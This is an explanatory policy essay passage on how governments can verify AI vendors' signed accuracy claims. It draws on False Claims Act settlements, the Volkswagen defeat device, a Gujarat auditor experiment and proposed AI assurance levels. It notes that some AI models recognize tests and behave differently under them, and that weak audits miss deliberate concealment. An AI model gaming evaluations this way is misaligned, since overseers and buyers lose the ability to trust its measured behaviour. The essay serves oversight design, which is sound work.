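| Georgia Tech Research Corporation | $875,000 | Reported a score for a network that didn't exist | Two former members of Georgia Tech's cybersecurity team sued |
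| LOGZONE | $507,144 | Gave itself a perfect 110; the government found −170 | The government assessed its systems |

ILC settled without admitting liability, according to Starks's *Defense and aerospace firm settles with government* (2026). Its former director will receive $2.35 million. The Justice Department's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144* likewise describes the claims against LOGZONE as allegations only. National Law Review's *LOGZONE Inc.’s $507,144 FCA Settlement* (2026) gives the company's own score. The Justice Department reports that Raytheon and a company that bought one of its businesses agreed to pay $8.4 million. Honeywell Aerospace agreed to pay about $2 million in September 2026.

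MORSE admitted the facts. According to the Justice Department's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*, MORSE reported the false score in January 2021 and learned the true one from the consultant in July 2022. It corrected the record in June 2023, three months after receiving a subpoena. A cryptographic signature would have made little difference, because nobody disputed who had submitted the score. The false score stayed on record for 29 months because nobody in the government had checked it.

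No published settlement under the Act appears to concern a false statement about how an AI model behaves. Legal Newsline reports that an AI company in San Jose paid $1.5 million, but that case concerned its eligibility for federal grants. Federal News Network's *Did a well-connected defense AI company mislead military commands* (2026) is more relevant because it raises the question of whether a contractor overstated its ability to predict world events, but it is not a finding of fraud.

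Consumer protection officials have gone further, taking action over companies' accuracy claims. In 2024, Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, which had told hospitals that its software for summarizing patients' records made severe errors less than once in 100,000 summaries. By the rule of three, supporting that claim would take about 300,000 summaries without a severe error. In 2025, the Federal Trade Commission acted against Workado, which had advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98 percent accurate. The commission said independent testing found the detector 53 percent accurate on general text. Neither company had to pay a fine.

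Fina and Suzor (2025), in *Federal AI Contracts and the New Era of False Claims Act Enforcement*, expect False Claims Act cases about AI to be hard to prove. Their law firm represents whistleblowers, so it has an interest in such cases, but the difficulties they describe are real. By the time a case reaches court, the developer may have changed the model, and nobody may be able to run the version the government bought. The developer can also argue that it didn't know about a flaw that emerged during training. The false statement must also be material, meaning it could have influenced the government's decision to pay. An agency that knowingly accepts some errors, or keeps paying after it learns of a problem, weakens its own case.

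A signed record would help with some of this. It would include the tested version's digest, so if Alder had to preserve those weights, an expert could repeat the test years later. If the contract made payment depend on an error rate below 1 percent, Alder would find it harder to argue that the rate didn't matter. Proving what Alder's staff knew would still take emails, test logs and witnesses.

### When a lie still pays

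Suppose Alder can win a $10 million contract by signing a false error rate, and that the lie is worth $4 million to it. If a court counts the whole price as the government's loss, triple damages are $30 million. With a 10 percent chance of getting caught, the expected cost is $3 million, so Alder would still come out ahead by lying. To deter the lie, the government needs

p × m × L > G

where p is the chance that Alder gets caught and has to pay, m is the multiple of the loss it pays, L is the loss, and G is what Alder gains from the lie. For a gain of $4 million, the required chance depends heavily on the other two numbers.

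| Loss counted | Multiple paid | Payment | Chance of getting caught needed to deter the lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 3 | $30 million | More than 13% |
| $10 million | 2 | $20 million | More than 20% |
| $5 million | 2 | $10 million | More than 40% |
| $1 million | 3 | $3 million | Even certainty is not enough |

The first row is a high estimate of what Alder would pay. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2025) notes that companies that settle commonly pay less than triple damages. In fourteen cybersecurity settlements, the firm had not seen a defendant fight beyond an early motion to dismiss. Alder could also argue that Heron was worth most of its price despite the errors, which would reduce the loss.

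The people who lie may not pay the penalty. ILC's alleged failures began in 2018, but Ingersoll Rand bought ILC Dover in June 2024 and says it inherited the problem. A sales manager at Alder who earns a bonus this year may care little about a settlement in 2032. But the government can bar a company from future contracts, and a public fraud case could drive away private customers. Both would add to the expected cost of lying, though a threat to bar one of the few leading AI developers may not be very credible.

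Raising the chance of detection is often easier than raising the penalty. If an agency repeated a random 20 percent of signed tests, and each repeat had an 80 percent chance of exposing a false score, Alder would face a 16 percent chance of getting caught. The expected cost of lying would be $4.8 million at triple damages, enough to deter the lie, but only $3.2 million at double damages.

Whistleblowers can raise the chance further, since someone at Alder probably knows if a score is false. A whistleblower's usual share of a $30 million recovery would be $4.5 million to $9 million, which could persuade an engineer to risk a career. Whistleblower suits accounted for more than $5.3 billion of the 2025 total, but they face some legal threat. Morrison Foerster's *True Facts About False Claims* (2026) reports that most district courts have rejected arguments that the suits are unconstitutional,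 but one federal judge in Florida accepted them, and several Supreme Court justices have shown interest in the question.

The Act also protects only federal money. Many states have similar laws, but a private hospital would have to sue for fraud or breach of contract. Regulators who aren't buying anything rely on other penalties. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. That fine is at most 0.2 percent of a covered company's annual revenue.

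### Volkswagen's emissions certificates

Carmakers can't sell a car in the United States without a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that it meets emission limits. Starting with the 2009 model year, Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars that recognized an emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only while the test lasted. The cars passed, but in normal driving they emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal limit, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

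The laboratory readings were accurate. A signed attestation of them would have been valid and true, but would have misled anyone who used it to predict the car's emissions on the road. Carmakers had to test cars already sold, and the EPA ran its own checks on a few dozen vehicles a year, but neither revealed the problem.

Researchers at West Virginia University found Volkswagen's excess emissions without looking for fraud. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit, wanted to show European lawmakers that diesel cars could meet strict emissions limits, and hired the university to test cars sold in the United States. In the spring of 2013, the researchers fitted portable instruments to three cars, two of them Volkswagens, and drove them on ordinary roads. The Volkswagens far exceeded the limit.

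Even then, Volkswagen didn't admit the truth for more than a year. According to the university's emissions center (CAFEE, 2019), the researchers submitted their final report in May 2014, Volkswagen announced a voluntary recall in December, and its engineers admitted to California's regulator, CARB, in September 2015 that they had used the software. In its notice *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, CARB credits the independent analysis with raising the questions that led officials to the software.

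A regulator that accepts signed test results should therefore also pay for measurements of the model in everyday use. The tester should use an ordinary customer account and mix the test questions with normal traffic. An AI model could behave differently under test even without a dishonest programmer, because some models recognize tests on their own. Outside researchers could rent a car and drive it without Volkswagen's permission, but an AI developer's terms of service may forbid the tests they want to run, so they may also need legal protection. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose "safe harbors" for auditors and safety researchers who act in good faith and follow established practices.

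A gap between Heron's signed score and its error rate in use would be weaker evidence of cheating than Volkswagen's road readings were, because graders can disagree and residents may ask harder questions than those on the test. A large gap would still be a good reason to investigate.

### Who pays the auditor

If Alder chooses and pays Northgate, Northgate risks losing a client whenever it reports a bad result. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that tested what happens when someone else chooses and pays the auditor. The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator, which required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired its own auditor.

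The rules already included safeguards. Auditors needed a government certificate, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. But a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000 rupees, and plants paid about 24,000 on average for an audit. At that price, many auditors probably weren't taking all the readings.

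The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the result.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

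Under the old system, 29 percent of audit readings falsely showed a plant to be within the legal limit, many of them just below it. The new system cut these false readings by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that the incentives caused most of the improvement.

The plants' average pollution also fell by a modest 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants. Those plants had the most to lose, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

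Duflo and colleagues made the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed, and the result may not carry over to other industries or countries. AI audits could be harder or easier to verify than pollution audits. A score is harder to verify if graders disagree about the answers. But a second auditor can test exactly the same model if the digest matches, whereas pollution varies from day to day.

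A regulator could copy most of the design. Developers would pay into a common fund, the regulator would assign auditors at random from a qualified list, and a public institute would repeat one test in five. Alder could then no longer replace Northgate with a more lenient auditor. The regulator should also watch for auditors whose prices are too low to cover the tests they claim to have run.

### How much auditors can see

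An auditor with no reason to please Alder can still miss a lie if Alder controls what the auditor sees. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels, which would show readers how much an audit could have detected.

| Level | Typical access and length | What it could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Questions to several versions of a model, plus some internal documents; weeks to a few months | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
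| 2, moderate | Partial access to the model's internals, test logs and staff; months | Sophisticated fraud and undisclosed systems | About $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Full access to models, and authority to examine any decision; several years | Collusion or compromised monitoring equipment | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous monitoring, hardware attestation and surprise inspections by several teams | Entirely new ways to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

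Brundage and colleagues call the cost estimates very uncertain. They recommend level 1 as a baseline for the most capable models and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they judged only level 1 achievable immediately, and thought the top two levels might become possible in 2027 if major investment began soon.

Level 1 audits can find mistakes and obvious gaps, but the auditor largely trusts the company on the rest. Level 2 auditors repeat some of the company's tests and check that the model they examined is the one in use. Only audits at the top two levels are designed to catch a company trying to deceive its auditor. Most buyers will therefore receive audits that assume the company is honest, even though dishonesty may be what worries them most. Northgate could make this clear to buyers by adding the assurance level to its signed record.

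Level 4 relies partly on the same cryptography as signed records. Brundage and colleagues warned that even this level couldn't rule out unknown weaknesses in long-used cryptographic methods. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed such weaknesses eleven months later.

Someone also has to check the auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose a tiered accreditation program and a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation under government-approved standards. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after the Enron scandal to inspect the firms that audit public companies. They would also require auditors to disclose their financial ties to developers and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. At level 3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay the auditor.

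Some proposals would attach legal benefits to certification by a licensed body. A California bill introduced in 2025, SB 813, would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI developers, and its initial version would have given certified developers some protection in injury lawsuits. This protection would give developers a strong reason to seek certification, but also to look for the most lenient certifier. The Gujarat auditors all had government certificates, so a license alone doesn't keep auditors honest. Random assignment and repeat tests would still be necessary.

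### What honest signers would pay

Audit fees are the biggest burden for small companies. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) reports a median value of about $1 million for a collection of more than 600 state AI contracts. A level 1 audit would cost 30 to 60 percent of that. A large developer could spread the same cost over a hundred such contracts and pay less than 1 percent on each. Many state contracts don't involve a frontier model, and a narrow test like Northgate's should be much cheaper, but the large company would keep its advantage. Small companies may also decide not to bid if an error in a signed record could lead to an expensive lawsuit, even one they would win.

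Matching the requirement to the risk would reduce this burden. A tool that suggests search terms might need only a test result signed by its developer, and the agency could repeat a random selection of these tests. A model that answers permit questions might need an independent test, and one that helps decide who receives benefits might need an auditor chosen and paid by the agency. The Federation of American Scientists recommends similar risk-based requirements and points to San José and Colorado as examples. Agencies would have to assign the risk level themselves, because vendors have an interest in describing their products as low-risk.

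Open models may have nobody to sign for them. A few volunteers might publish a model and then move on, with no money for an audit and no contract with any user. Other people might publish hundreds of retrained versions. If agencies accepted only records signed by a developer, they would exclude many of these models for reasons unrelated to their behavior. But anyone can download an open model, compute its digest and test it. A hosting company, a university or the agency itself could sign the result, and every user of the same files and settings could rely on it.

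Public funding would help both groups. A government institute could test widely used open models and a random selection of products from small companies, then publish signed results for every agency to use. The developers wouldn't choose or pay the tester, so this would also remove the conflict of interest found in Gujarat. The institute's budget would limit how many models it could test, so it would have to choose them by number of users and potential harm. Otherwise, companies with the best political connections might get their models tested first.

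Legal penalties can also push signers toward vague claims. A careful lawyer would advise Alder to sign a statement that "Heron has robust safeguards consistent with industry practice" instead of one that gives an error rate, which a test could disprove. Heavier penalties would make that advice more persuasive.

The solution is for the buyer to write the claim. A standard form could require specific figures, as the Permit Office does, instead of general assurances. Standard claims would also let buyers compare products and save small companies the cost of negotiating different terms with every agency. But the terms need careful drafting. The Federation of American Scientists notes that states often adopt contracts that another state has negotiated, which saves money but can spread a badly written clause to many governments at once.

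Finally, signed records could become paperwork that replaces testing, which was OMB's complaint about software attestations. Under the old system in Gujarat, for example, plants submitted reports and auditors collected fees, but the regulator considered the readings so unreliable that it barely reviewed them. A rule that pays for collecting records but not for repeating any tests would probably end the same way. If an agency can't afford both, it would learn more from running its own test of 300 questions on Heron than from filing another signed statement.
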